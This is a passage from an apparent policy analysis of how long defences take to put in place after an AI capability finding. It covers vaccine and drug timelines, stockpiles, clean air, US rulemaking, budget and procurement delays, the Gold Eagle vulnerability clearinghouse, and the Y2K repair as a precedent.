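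Even so, 326 days was exceptional. GloPID-R's *The need for speed* puts the previous record for any vaccine at four years. Phase III trials normally take 26 to 48 months, but those for the first COVID-19 vaccines took about four months. Regulators reviewed the results in less than a month instead of a year.

China was faster because it did not wait for Phase III results. It authorised Sinopharm's vaccine for emergency use on day 193, a week after the trial began, relying on evidence about safety and the immune response.

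### What made COVID-19 vaccines fast

Researchers had already studied the related coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, so they knew to target the virus's spike protein and how to hold it in the right shape. Companies also had vaccine platforms, which are standard designs that can carry instructions for a new target. In 2016 the US government had awarded Moderna up to $125 million to develop a Zika vaccine on its mRNA platform. Moderna drew on that experience in 2020 and made its first batches 42 days after the genome came out.

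Governments then paid for manufacturing at risk, which means making doses before anyone knows whether the vaccine works. AstraZeneca signed its first production agreements in April 2020 and started commercial-scale manufacturing that summer, during Phase II trials. Some of these investments failed. The EU had ordered up to 405 million doses from the German company CureVac before a trial found its vaccine only 48% effective.

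Developers also overlapped the trial phases and cut the idle time between steps. CEPI estimates that time spent waiting for handovers and decisions fell from about 12 months to less than three weeks.

The pandemic itself helped, because a Phase III trial ends only when enough volunteers have fallen ill. If half of N volunteers receive a placebo, a share r of that half falls ill each month and the trial needs E placebo cases, it takes roughly

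t = 2E / (rN) months

A vaccine trial with 40,000 volunteers would take just under two months to reach the 150 cases it needs if 0.4% fell ill each month. If infections were 20 times rarer, it would take more than three years. Researchers in Liberia ran into this problem in 2015. They had planned to enrol about 28,000 people in an Ebola vaccine trial but stopped at 1,500 because the epidemic there was ending.

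An unfamiliar agent could take away several of these advantages. Scientists might not know which part of it to target, particularly if its maker had altered it to evade immunity. Existing vaccine platforms might not work against it, since even mRNA doesn't work for every type of pathogen. Strict lockdowns, or an attack confined to one city, could leave a trial with too few infections to show whether a vaccine works. Governments would probably still fund factories early in a severe pandemic, but they would first have to know which vaccines to back.

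CEPI estimates that vaccine developers who combined the best practices of 2020 could reach authorisation in 250 to 300 days. That estimate assumes experience with a related pathogen, a suitable platform and enough doses for trials, so a vaccine against an unfamiliar agent would probably take longer.

### Two vaccines that came late

US scientists identified a new influenza virus in mid-April 2009, and regulators approved vaccines against it five months later, on 15 September. This was much faster than for COVID-19 because regulators treat a new flu vaccine as a change of strain in a familiar product and don't ask for a new efficacy trial.

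But the virus grew poorly in the chicken eggs that manufacturers used to make the vaccine. In July officials had expected 120 million doses by mid-October, but they had only about 16 million on 23 October, around the time infections peaked. Roughly a quarter of Americans eventually got the vaccine, most of them after the peak. The delay came from production, so quicker authorisation would have helped little.

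The Ebola vaccine now called Ervebo took far longer. It had protected monkeys by 2005, but nobody had tested it in people when a huge epidemic began in West Africa in 2014. A trial in Guinea showed in 2015 that it worked, and European and American regulators approved it in late 2019.

### The plan for a vaccine in 100 days

CEPI wants the world to be able to produce a vaccine within 100 days of recognising a new pandemic threat. CEPI's *The 100 Days Mission* defines this as having a vaccine ready for a first authorisation and for manufacture at scale, so protecting a whole population would take longer.

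| Step | Time allowed | What must exist beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Adapt a vaccine and make trial doses | About 30 days | Prototype vaccines for related viruses, and factories on standby |
| Test it in people | About 60 days | Trial sites ready to start, and early signs in the blood that reliably predict protection |
| File and review the results | About 10 days | Regulators who have agreed in advance what evidence they will accept |

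The plan also needs surveillance good enough to recognise the threat quickly. Prototypes are feasible because fewer than 30 virus families are known to cause human disease. If a prototype for the right family exists, CEPI thinks designing the new vaccine could take two days.

Most of the time saved comes from authorising the vaccine before a Phase III trial has shown that it prevents disease. Regulators would judge the vaccine by the immune response it produced and limit the first doses to people at highest risk, while researchers kept collecting evidence. CEPI accepts that this would make sense only in a grave emergency, and that some situations would still need more than 300 days.

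One precedent it cites is a chikungunya vaccine that US regulators agreed to judge by immune response. They approved it in 2023, then suspended its licence in August 2025 after reports of serious side effects. Immune response may still have been a good guide to protection, but the reports illustrate the risk of missing rare harms. An emergency vaccine would have an even shorter safety record.

### The 2026 Ebola outbreak as a test

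In May 2026 WHO declared an international emergency over an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The virus is a relative of the Ebola virus that the Ervebo vaccine protects against. CEPI awarded its first vaccine contracts within two weeks. The Serum Institute of India took 14 days to make enough of one vaccine's active ingredient for the first trials.

In the Bundibugyo emergency, the first volunteers received doses 80 days after the first reported case (Lurie and Kelland, 2026, *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough*). This took more than twice as long in the West African epidemic. At day 100 of the Bundibugyo emergency, there was still no approved vaccine.

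The Phase 2/3 trial, called Tumaini, began testing Ervebo in October to see whether it also protects against Bundibugyo. A vaccine designed for Bundibugyo joined the trial on 30 November (CEPI, *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC*, 2026), about 28 weeks after the emergency declaration. Pfizer and BioNTech also took about 28 weeks to get from the SARS-CoV-2 genome to their Phase III trial.

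By this measure, six years of preparation had not made the world faster than it was in 2020, although the starting points differ and eastern Congo is a much harder place to run a trial. Scientifically, this was a fairly easy case because a related virus already had a licensed vaccine and the new vaccine's makers knew their platform well.

allAfrica's *Two New Candidate Vaccines to Join Ebola Trial As Treatment Research Advances* reports that WHO expects results in early 2027. Nobody has used the 100-day plan's biggest shortcut, which would be to authorise the vaccine on its immune response alone.

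The outbreak kept growing in the meantime. CEPI's *New research set to strengthen epidemic intelligence and modelling* (2026) reports more than 7,200 confirmed cases by 13 September. By 30 November there were over 12,100, with nearly 6,000 deaths. Even a working vaccine may be hard to get to the right people. Tumaini vaccinates the contacts of confirmed patients, but Associated Press' *Testing of Ebola vaccine begins in Congo* (2026) reports new cases among people whom health workers were not monitoring as contacts.

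Lurie and Kelland, who work for CEPI, blame weaknesses throughout the process and say the organisation needed another $128 million to keep its programme on track. CEPI benefits from that explanation, but the dates support it, since making the doses took weeks while arranging and running the trials took months.

### Preparation and the cancelled mRNA projects

The 100-day target is "not yet achievable in many areas", according to the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026). In the year it reviewed, only three vaccine candidates for the diseases it tracks advanced to the next trial phase. Research funding for those diseases, excluding COVID-19 and two newly added ones, fell by 29% in 2024.

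In September 2026, Norway and the UK together pledged up to $240 million for CEPI's 2027 to 2031 plan (CEPI, 2026). In October, CEPI added up to $8.2 million for a programme that keeps West African trial sites staffed and ready between outbreaks (allAfrica, *Strengthening Africa's Outbreak-Ready Evidence Generation Capabilities*, 2026).

The largest setback came in August 2025, when BARDA, the US federal agency that funds the development of medical countermeasures, ended 22 mRNA projects. The government valued the projects at $500 million, though this was probably the most the contracts could have paid. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, argued that mRNA vaccines protect poorly against respiratory infections and said the money would go to other platforms.

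Nobody has measured how many days the cancellations would add to a future response. The loss could matter most for influenza, because mRNA manufacturers don't need eggs and could avoid the problem that delayed the 2009 vaccine. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat says the US accounts for 72% of mRNA candidates in human trials, so other countries can't easily make up the difference.

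Work on the platform has continued elsewhere. Moderna has built factories in the UK, Canada and Australia, and a WHO-backed programme has passed the technology to 11 manufacturers in poorer countries. CEPI is paying up to $58.5 million for Moderna's Bundibugyo vaccine, which entered human trials in Canada in August 2026, according to allAfrica's *Uganda Launches Africa's First MMA Ebola Vaccine Trial Amid Outbreak* (2026). The $58.5 million is about an eighth of the listed value of the cancelled projects.

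### Treatments

An existing drug can become available sooner than a vaccine. US regulators authorised the antiviral remdesivir for COVID-19 111 days after the virus's genome was published. In June 2020, about five months after the genome was published, a British trial showed that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saved lives among the sickest patients. Paxlovid, a new antiviral pill, took 711 days from the same starting point to be authorised in the US, even though Pfizer's chemists could start from a compound they had designed after the SARS outbreak.

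The Bundibugyo response followed a similar pattern. A trial of remdesivir and an existing antibody treatment began in July 2026, more than four months before the virus-specific vaccine entered Tumaini.

Few new drugs are in reserve. In 2025 the US closed a group of antiviral research centres with about $577 million in funding. One hopeful exception is a long-lasting influenza drug. In a trial of 5,000 adults, a single dose gave about 76% protection over a full season. A government could stockpile such a drug, but it would protect only against influenza.

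### What stockpiles can supply

During the 2009 flu pandemic, the US Strategic National Stockpile sent 11 million courses of antiviral drugs to the states in about a week. It also gave out about 85 million N95 respirators, close-fitting masks that filter out at least 95% of fine particles, but the government mostly failed to replace them.

When COVID-19 arrived, the stockpile had about 12 million N95s left, roughly 0.3% of the 3.5 billion that officials estimated the country could need in a severe pandemic. In March 2020 the government announced plans to buy 500 million over 18 months. At that pace, buying 3.5 billion would take ten and a half years. Manufacturers expanded production, but other countries were also trying to buy masks.

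Stored goods also expire. N95 masks last about five years, so a stockpile of 500 million needs 100 million new ones every year to stay the same size. Hospitals could use the older masks for everyday work before they expire, which would recover some of the cost. Flu antivirals keep for around seven to ten years, and regulators sometimes extend their expiry dates after testing them.

Vaccines are harder to keep. The US had bought more than 20 million doses of Jynneos, which protects against smallpox and mpox, but its stockpile held only about 2,400 usable doses when mpox spread internationally in May 2022. Most of the rest had expired. The government owned enough bulk vaccine for millions more doses, but the manufacturer, Bavarian Nordic, first had to put it into vials, which took months.

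Poorer countries had even less. Gavi, which buys vaccines for them, approved a global mpox stockpile in 2025, and allAfrica's *Global Initiative Launched to Improve Access to Mpox Vaccines* (2026) reports that the stockpile launched on 27 August 2026. That was more than four years after the 2022 outbreak began, although the vaccine had been on the market throughout.

### Respirators and clean air

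A reusable respirator has a rubber-like facepiece and replaceable filters. It can last for years, so a country can stockpile far fewer of them than disposable masks. Supplying 10 million essential workers with one disposable mask a day for six months takes about 1.8 billion masks. The same workers would need 10 million reusable respirators and some spare filters. Workers have to clean the respirators, however, and many find it harder to talk while wearing one.

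Cleaner air protects people who aren't wearing anything. In a well-mixed room, the concentration of airborne virus settles at about

C = E / (λV)

where E is the amount infected people breathe out each hour, V is the volume of the room and λ is how many times an hour clean air replaces that volume. Filters that raise λ from 2 to 6 cut the concentration by two-thirds. If someone in that room also wears a respirator that lets in a tenth of the particles, the dose falls to a thirtieth (1/3 × 1/10). People standing close to an infected person get less benefit from the room's filters, because the air between them hasn't mixed yet.

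A school can plug in a portable air filter in a day. Improving ventilation across a country's buildings would take years, but owners can start now and benefit straight away, because cleaner air also reduces colds, flu and exposure to wildfire smoke. As with spare transformers, these benefits make the spending easier to justify while the AI threat is uncertain.

These measures would do little against Ebola, which spreads mainly through contact with body fluids. Health workers need gloves, gowns and training for that.

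### How much time AI can save

AI already helps design vaccines and drugs. VaxSeer, a system from MIT, predicts which influenza strains a seasonal vaccine should target. In 2025, its makers tested it on ten past seasons, and its choices for one major type of flu beat the WHO's in nine of them. An AI-assisted open-science project has also produced a candidate drug against coronaviruses.

Vaccine design was already quick. Moderna settled on its COVID-19 design two days after the genome came out, which is 0.6% of the 326 days the fastest vaccine took to reach authorisation. Even if AI had halved the 103 days before Pfizer and BioNTech's human trials, authorisation would have come only 16% sooner, and half the world would have had a dose about 8% sooner.

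AI may save more time in the routine parts of the process. In 2020 Pfizer used it to check and clean its trial data within 22 hours of the last entries, a job that normally takes three to six weeks. That saved far more time than a faster design could have. AI can also help developers choose trial sites where infections are about to rise.

Some delays are biological. A full immune response takes two to three weeks to appear, and a second dose may come four weeks after the first. The biggest gain would come from an early blood test that reliably predicted protection, because regulators could then act before the Phase III trial finished. Researchers at Oxford and the Ellison Institute are using AI to look for signs that predict protection in data from deliberately infected volunteers. CEPI warned in 2022 that gaps in the understanding of immunity limited this work more than computing did. Regulators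 still have no general test of this kind.

Finding a new drug can take years, so faster design could save much more time there, though the drug would still need human trials.

Toner mentions the idea of using the newest models to make vaccines against viruses designed with older ones. A better model might well design a vaccine in an afternoon, but nobody would get it sooner unless trials and factories were ready too. Developers of the Bundibugyo vaccines had access to far better AI than was available in 2020, but trials and funding still held the vaccines back.

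### What a general AI finding can set in motion

A finding that a model could help novices make biological weapons doesn't show which pathogen they would choose. Governments can still respond by preparing some defences, but not those that depend on knowing the pathogen.

| Defence | Can work start at the finding? | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Masks and respirators | Yes | About 18 months for 500 million N95s, on the US plan of 2020 |
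| Air cleaning | Yes | A day for one room, years for a country |
| Prototype vaccines, trial sites and standby factories | Yes | Years |
| Vaccines against known pathogens | Yes, for those a government selects | Months if bulk vaccine exists, years if it still needs trials |
| Vaccine against a new pathogen | No | 100 days is the target and 326 the COVID-19 record, both to first authorisation |

Governments can partly prepare for known pathogens in advance because they can guess which ones an attacker might choose. The US already holds enough smallpox vaccine for its whole population. Marburg, Nipah and Lassa viruses have no approved vaccine, and a capability-test finding about known threats would be a good reason to finish developing the candidate vaccines now in trials.

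For a new pathogen, the warning interval drops out of the time margin altogether. Suppose the attack comes W + A days after the finding and scientists need another d days to identify the pathogen. The vaccine is then ready L days after that, so the margin is

M = (W + A) − (W + A + d + L) = −(d + L)

A longer warning can't make this positive by itself. It helps only if governments use the time to reduce d, through better surveillance, or L, through prototypes and standby factories.

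Stockpiled protection matters most during those d + L days. If cases double every week, they multiply about 20,000-fold in 100 days. If respirators and cleaner air slow the doubling to every two weeks, cases multiply about 140-fold over the same period, and far fewer people are infected before the first doses arrive.

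## How long governments take to make rules, vote money and buy

A health department can't order a billion respirators until the legislature votes the money and officials sign a contract. Other defences also depend on government. Many DNA suppliers won't screen orders until a law makes them, and small water utilities need grants before they can hire anyone. Regulators took 29 months to approve the text of the grid-monitoring standard, and utilities had no duty to start work until then.

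The defensive lead time therefore often includes months or years in which nobody is building anything. Most examples here are American because the companies that announced the findings are American and the US publishes dates for each stage.

### Making a rule

A US agency normally publishes a proposed rule, invites comments, revises the text and issues a final rule with a compliance date. The White House can take up to 90 days to review an important proposal and another 90 to review the final version. The public typically gets up to 60 days to comment, and a major rule can't take effect until 60 days after publication. These periods add up to about ten months, not counting the time the agency spends revising the text.

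Drafting and revising a rule take up most of the process, and these steps have no general time limit. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, studied 16 significant rules and found that they took about four years on average, ranging from about one year to nearly 14.

National Law Review's *HHS Issues Long-Awaited HIPAA Privacy Rule Updates to Enhance Coordination of Care* (2026) describes a fairly slow rulemaking. The US health department proposed changes to its privacy rules in late 2020 and issued the final version on 16 November 2026. Hospitals and insurers have until July 2027 to comply, about six and a half years after the proposal.

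Governments don't always make rules faster when the subject is urgent. In March 2022, after several damaging cyberattacks, Congress ordered CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, to write a rule requiring companies that run critical infrastructure to report serious incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. CISA estimated that its draft would cover about 316,000 organisations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026).

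| Date | Step | Months since the law |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Congress passes the law | 0 |
| April 2024 | CISA publishes its proposed rule | 25 |
| October 2025 | CISA misses the legal deadline for the final rule | 43 |
| May 2026 | CISA misses its next target | 50 |
| September 2026 | CISA misses another target | 54 |
| 1 October 2026 | White House review of the final rule begins | 55 |
| 10 November 2026 | Review still pending | 56 |
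| Early 2027 | Rule likely to take effect | About 59 |

The target of May 2026 comes from Poireault, and the forecast for 2027 from National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026).

Congress had allowed three and a half years for the rule, so it would have been slow even if CISA had met every deadline. Comments on the draft closed in July 2024, and CISA then took 27 months to send a final text to the White House. Many of the comments asked for a narrower scope, less paperwork and closer agreement with other federal reporting rules (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026). A shutdown of CISA's parent department also disrupted the schedule (SC Media, *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September*, 2026).

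In the meantime, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA. A company that suffers an AI-assisted attack can often keep it from the government, which makes it harder to measure how long attackers take to start using new AI capabilities.

The European Union was quicker to create a similar duty but had trouble applying it. In December 2020 the European Commission proposed the NIS2 directive, which includes a 72-hour reporting rule. National governments had until October 2024 to write it into their own laws, but in May 2025 the Commission formally warned 19 of the 27 that they hadn't finished.

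### Voting the money

The US government's financial year starts on 1 October, and agencies begin planning for it about 18 months earlier. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the agencies' planning round for fiscal 2027 was already over. An agency could add a new programme to its plans for fiscal 2028, send them to the White House budget office in autumn 2026 and expect them to reach Congress around February 2027. The money would then arrive on 1 October 2027 at the earliest, almost 18 months after the announcement. Congress could add the money to the 2027 budget itself, but the money would not be available until that budget passed.

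Congress last finished all its regular spending bills on time in 1996. Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) reports that the House had passed three of the 12 bills for fiscal 2027 and the Senate had passed none before its election recess. A stopgap law funds the government until 11 December 2026.

Stopgap budgets are particularly bad for new defences. They mostly continue existing programmes at last year's rate and generally rule out new ones unless Congress makes an exception (Mondaq, *FY2027 Federal Funding*, 2026). Even after Congress passes a full budget, agencies cannot award grants and contracts until the budget office releases the money.

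### Buying

To buy something, officials write down what they need, invite bids, compare them and sign a contract. A losing bidder can protest to GAO, which has up to 100 days to decide. In 2018, GAO reported that the time from invitation to award ranged from less than a month to more than four years across 129 contracts related to weapon systems.

Delivery comes even later. In 2010 the US government hired a small company, Newport Medical Instruments, to design a cheap portable ventilator for the national stockpile. A larger company bought Newport in 2012 and later got out of the contract. The government then turned to Philips. Regulators cleared the Philips design in July 2019, and the government ordered 10,000 ventilators. None had arrived when COVID-19 reached the US, more than nine years after the first contract.

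### Zika, COVID-19 and the vote on bird flu

Congress can vote money outside the annual budget. On 22 February 2016 President Obama formally asked for about $1.9 billion to fight Zika, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause severe brain damage in unborn babies. In April, while the request was pending, his administration moved $589 million from other accounts, mostly money set aside for Ebola. Obama signed a law providing $1.1 billion on 29 September, 220 days after his request. The parties had spent much of that time arguing over where the money should come from and whether clinics linked to Planned Parenthood could receive any.

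On 24 February 2020 the Trump administration asked for $2.5 billion to fight COVID-19. Congress approved $8.3 billion, and the president signed the law on 6 March, 11 days after the request.

The difference between visible harm and a forecast only partly explains how quickly Congress votes money. Zika was already harming babies in Brazil and spreading in Puerto Rico when Obama made his request, and Congress still took two months to settle the argument after the first local infections in Florida, in late July. When Congress voted money for COVID-19, only about a dozen people in the US had died of it, but Italian towns were under lockdown and stock markets had plunged, so members could expect the same trouble at home within weeks.

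A forecast alone has sometimes been enough to get money voted. On 1 November 2005 President Bush asked for $7.1 billion to prepare for a flu pandemic. The bird flu strain that worried him had killed about 60 people in Asia but did not spread easily between people. Congress provided $3.8 billion before the end of December. Hurricane Katrina had embarrassed the government two months before the request, which probably helped persuade Congress.

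A test finding about an AI model is harder to act on than any of these, because it may come before there are any victims. Suppose an AI-assisted attack has a 10% chance each year and would cost $50 billion, and a programme costing $1 billion a year would halve the damage. The programme would prevent an average of $2.5 billion in damage a year, so it is worth paying for. But there is a 59% chance of no attack in five years (0.9⁵), in which case the minister would have spent $5 billion without any visible benefit.

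### From Mythos Preview to Gold Eagle

The first official reactions to Mythos Preview were fast because they needed no new law or money. Within weeks, finance authorities and the UK government sent letters and held briefings about the risk, and the UK's AI Security Institute published its own test results. In Washington, companies with early access warned that the model could undermine the security of critical infrastructure, and officials began to discuss tighter control of AI releases.

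*The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) describes how the American response then wavered. One senior White House economic adviser wanted developers to prove models safe before release, as drug companies must with new drugs. People close to the technology industry objected, and on 2 June President Trump signed a much milder executive order that set up voluntary pre-release testing. Less than two weeks later the administration restricted access to Anthropic's models and delayed OpenAI's newest release. It lifted both restrictions at the end of June.

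The June order also gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse for software flaws, according to National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). Such a clearinghouse collects reports of flaws, removes duplicates, checks which are real and helps decide what to fix first. The government launched it as Gold Eagle on 14 July, 98 days after the Mythos announcement. That was 12 days late, but still very quick for a new federal programme.

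### What Gold Eagle had delivered by late 2026

The White House (2026) said at the launch that Gold Eagle had already begun to receive and prioritise flaws, but gave no figures. It also said the programme used "the existing authorities and resources of the federal government", so the launch came with no new money for the people who fix flaws.

Two weeks later the administration still hadn't published guidance on how companies could take part or how it would protect the information they sent (K&L Gates, *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*, 2026). On 14 August CISA announced software to receive, check and sort AI-generated reports on a large scale. The software adds to VINCE, a reporting platform CISA already used (ExecutiveGov, *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, 2026). Z.ai announced its open-weight model GLM-5.3 on the same day.

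By late 2026, Gold Eagle had an organisation, a way to receive reports and software to sort them. There seems to be no public count of the flaws it has handled or the fixes that followed, so its effect on security is unknown. A low count would not necessarily mean failure, since the programme may keep unpatched flaws secret. But it could publish a total without helping attackers.

In Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, thinks the programme could be valuable if it checks reports before maintainers see them and sends fixes to everyone affected. She also says the Carnegie Mellon University centre that handles the reports lacks the money for enough analysts, and that a central store of unpatched flaws would tempt attackers. Dan Lorenc, the head of Chainguard,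 doubts the value of the checking because companies have become better at it themselves, but he thinks the government could usefully tell people which flaws matter and what to do about them.

Gold Eagle does little to speed up repair, the slowest part of the work. In Infosecurity Magazine's *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management*, the security specialist Jacob Krell points out that coordination doesn't supply engineers or maintenance periods for installing fixes. Open-source maintainers were already receiving about seven times as many reports from Anthropic as they could fix, so sorting reports won't clear the backlog by itself. The programme is also voluntary, and Mondaq's *The White House's "Gold Eagle" Cybersecurity Initiative* (2026) notes that it can't force anyone to patch.

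Gold Eagle also relies on a 2015 law that Congress has extended only until 11 December 2026. The law protects companies from some lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* quotes an official as saying that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" without it.

The House put an extension of the cyber information-sharing law to 2035 in its annual defence bill. On 14 July, the day of Gold Eagle's launch, the Senate failed to open debate on its own version of the bill because of disputes over Iran and spending, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026). Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, won't accept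 a long extension unless it includes a provision on free speech. An unrelated dispute could therefore undermine the government's main practical response to Mythos.

### Why restrictions are tempting

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that the weakness of ordinary policymaking pushes governments towards emergency restrictions. They point out that better defences need legislators to provide money, agencies to cooperate and many local organisations to act. In the US, many people and procedures can each stop or delay this. A restriction on an AI company, however, needs only a decision by the president, and the company bears most of the cost.

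The essay calls an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on anticipated harm, limits people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal process of government. The June restrictions did all three. The essay mentions the executive order only as a rumour, so it seems to have been written before the events that fit its description.

Derek Thompson, whom Kapoor and Narayanan are answering, believes AI's dangers are too new and unpredictable for ordinary policy and can justify such measures. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing before release can give defenders extra time, but they think restrictions would have to be much harsher to give more than a few months. The June suspension of Fable 5 gave far less than that, and lasted less than half as long as organisations typically take to finish fixing a known flaw.

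Their remedy may be harder to carry out than they suggest. They say that better defences impose no costs on AI companies, but somebody has to pay for them. Power companies opposed the extension of the grid-monitoring standard, and three states went to court over cybersecurity checks for water systems. Some of the delay comes from disagreement about who should pay, so more competent administration wouldn't remove it.

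Leicht and Phillips-Robins describe another drawback of improvised restrictions. If a developer found dangerous biological abilities in its next model and expected an arbitrary ban, its executives might hesitate to tell the government, which would give officials less warning.

### Whether emergency powers shorten the whole process

| Stage | Ordinary process | Fast emergency example |
|---|---|---|
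| Binding rule | About 4 years on average in GAO's sample | Under 2 months for a workplace COVID-19 rule, blocked 10 weeks later |
| Money | About 18 months from planning to the start of the financial year | 11 days for COVID-19 |
| Contract award | Under a month to over 4 years for weapons | 12 days for General Motors' ventilators |
| Delivery | None more than 9 years after the first contract for a stockpile ventilator | Almost 5 months for 30,000 General Motors ventilators |

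The workplace vaccination rule shows the risk of hurrying the legal stage. In September 2021 President Biden announced that large employers would have to require COVID-19 vaccination or regular testing. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration issued an emergency standard on 5 November, and the Supreme Court blocked it on 13 January 2022. Agencies can lawfully skip the proposal stage when they show good cause. GAO found that agencies issued about 35% of major rules between 2003 and 2010 without a published proposal, though some of these were routine. A court may be less willing to let an agency skip that stage when the rule imposes a large new duty based on a forecast.

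Orders within the government are safer and faster. CISA can tell federal agencies to fix flaws without consulting the public, and in 2026 it cut the time allowed for fixing the most critical flaws to as little as three days. But Krell says agencies were already missing CISA's earlier deadlines, so shorter deadlines may not speed up repairs.

Ventilators are the strongest example in favour of emergency powers. On 27 March 2020 President Trump ordered the use of the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to make General Motors build them. The company signed a contract on 8 April and had built all 30,000 by about the start of September. The whole process, including manufacturing, took about five months, but General Motors was copying a working design from a company called Ventec. The government's own design had taken nine years, and an emergency order could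 not have shortened that to five months.

An order also can't do much to speed up installation. If regulators had written the grid-monitoring standard in one month instead of 29, the last utilities would still have had more than five years from the original order to comply (92 − 28 = 64 months).

Emergency powers therefore shorten the total time when a usable product and spare production capacity already exist. Otherwise they mainly speed up approval and funding, and the technical work takes about as long as it would without them.

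### Money and plans in place before an emergency

A standing fund lets officials spend without waiting for a vote. After Zika, Congress created a small reserve for infectious diseases. In January 2020 the health department could draw up to $105 million from it, about a month before the White House requested emergency money for COVID-19. That was little more than 1% of what Congress later provided, but early money can pay for tests and contracts that would otherwise be delayed.

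The US has had a similar cyber fund since 2021, with $100 million spread over five years. The homeland security secretary can release money by declaring that a significant incident has happened or is about to happen. A finding like the one about Mythos Preview probably wouldn't qualify, because it doesn't identify a particular attack.

Congress could instead make some of the money available when a model crosses a capability threshold. It would have to decide who judges whether a model has crossed the threshold, since developers often say only that they can't rule it out. Releasing a small amount on that weaker evidence, and more after independent confirmation, would limit the cost of a false alarm.

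Money can't replace skilled staff or agreed procedures. Leicht and Phillips-Robins want the government to hire more technical experts and expand CAISI, its model-testing centre. They also want the government to decide how it will assess open-weight models before one alarms officials, because nobody can write good standards during a crisis. The government could start these measures under existing powers, but Congress would eventually have to provide money and hiring authority.

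Planners can prepare the purchases too. The method in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* gives each defence a latest useful date, and a ministry could use these dates to decide which contracts to negotiate first. With a standing fund and a contract ready to sign, the ministry could order respirators within days of a finding, though manufacturers would still need time to make them.

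## The Y2K repair as a defence with a known deadline

In the late 1990s, governments and companies around the world repaired the many computer programs that couldn't handle the date 1 January 2000, a fault known as the Year 2000 problem, or Y2K. Everybody knew that deadline, whereas people defending against AI-assisted attacks seldom know when they have to be ready. Y2K is therefore a useful test of how much a fixed deadline helps.

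### How two digits became a worldwide fault

*The Y2K problem* traces the fault to the 1960s and 1970s, when storage was so expensive that programmers recorded years with two digits, such as 65 for 1965. A program could calculate someone's age by subtracting these two-digit years. In 1999, it would correctly calculate the age of someone born in 1965 as 34 (99 − 65). In 2000, it would calculate −65 (0 − 65), because it treated 00 as 1900.

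A program with the Y2K bug might give wrong answers instead of crashing. In *Y2K* (2026), a former programmer at British Columbia's health ministry points out that people notice a crash within minutes, while wrong answers can pile up for weeks as refused claims and bad payments.

An ordinary bug affects one product at a time, but the two-digit year was in so many programs that a bank, its telephone company and its power supplier could all have had trouble on the same morning. Other failures would come earlier or later. A program that calculates the end date of a loan has to handle dates in 2000 well in advance, while an accounting program may fail only when it produces its first yearly report after the date change. The consultancy Gartner expected failures from before 1998 until 2003, with only some of them at midnight on 1 January 2000.

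### How much of the warning people used

| Date | Event | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| 1970s | Warnings appear in specialist publications | 20 to 30 years |
| 1989 | The US Social Security Administration starts work | 10 to 11 years |
| September 1993 | Peter de Jager's article "Doomsday 2000" attracts wide attention | Just over 6 years |
| Late 1995 | A working group of federal agencies first meets | About 4 years |
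| February 1997 | GAO lists Y2K as a high risk to the federal government | 35 months |
| February 1998 | President Clinton creates the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion | 23 months |
| October 1998 | Congress votes emergency money and protects firms that share information | 14 months |
| March 1999 | Target date for finishing the federal repairs | 9 months |
| December 1999 | Officials report 99.9% of critical federal systems ready | Under a month |

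The dates from late 1995 onwards come from GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000), a review of what the government had learned.

Progress was slow at first. In May 1997, about 18 months after the working group first met, 21% of critical systems at the 24 main departments and agencies were ready. At that pace the federal government would have finished in early 2003. The real pace of repair was probably slower, because some of the ready systems would never have had the fault. The other 79% took 31 months, so the government did most of the work in about two and a half years, after more than 20 years of warnings.

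Some of the delay was sensible. Four-digit years would have used scarce storage in the 1970s, and companies scrapped many programs from that period long before 2000. Late starters could also buy tools that partly automated the repair. The clearest waste was that programmers kept writing new software with the old fault. The British Columbia programmer noticed it in his part of the ministry's claims system around 1983, but managers chose not to worry. The ministry later had to hire skilled contractors to repair its systems.

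Early in 1998, the White House budget office moved the target for finishing federal repairs from November 1999 to March 1999, which left nine months for final tests and late repairs. Only 13 of the 24 agencies met the new target. In April, GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (1999) still listed contingency plans and end-to-end tests as unfinished work. *Government nearly ready for 2000, administration says* (Dorobek, 1999) reported that 99% of critical systems were ready by November. The earlier target meant that agencies that missed it could still finish before the real deadline, though the government's critical systems had a margin of only a few weeks.

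### How organisations did the work

GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Crisis*, a guide published in 1997, told agencies to identify their critical systems, plan the conversion and set aside enough resources for testing. In practice the work had five steps.

1. Staff made an inventory of their systems. Many organisations discovered that their existing lists were inaccurate or that they had none.
2. They assessed which systems used dates, what would happen if each one failed, and whether to repair, replace or retire it.
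3. Programmers made the repairs. The most thorough method was to store all four digits of the year.
4. Testers moved the clock forward and checked each program, first alone and then together with the systems that exchanged data with it.
5. Managers wrote contingency plans for carrying on if a system failed anyway, for example by processing payments by hand.

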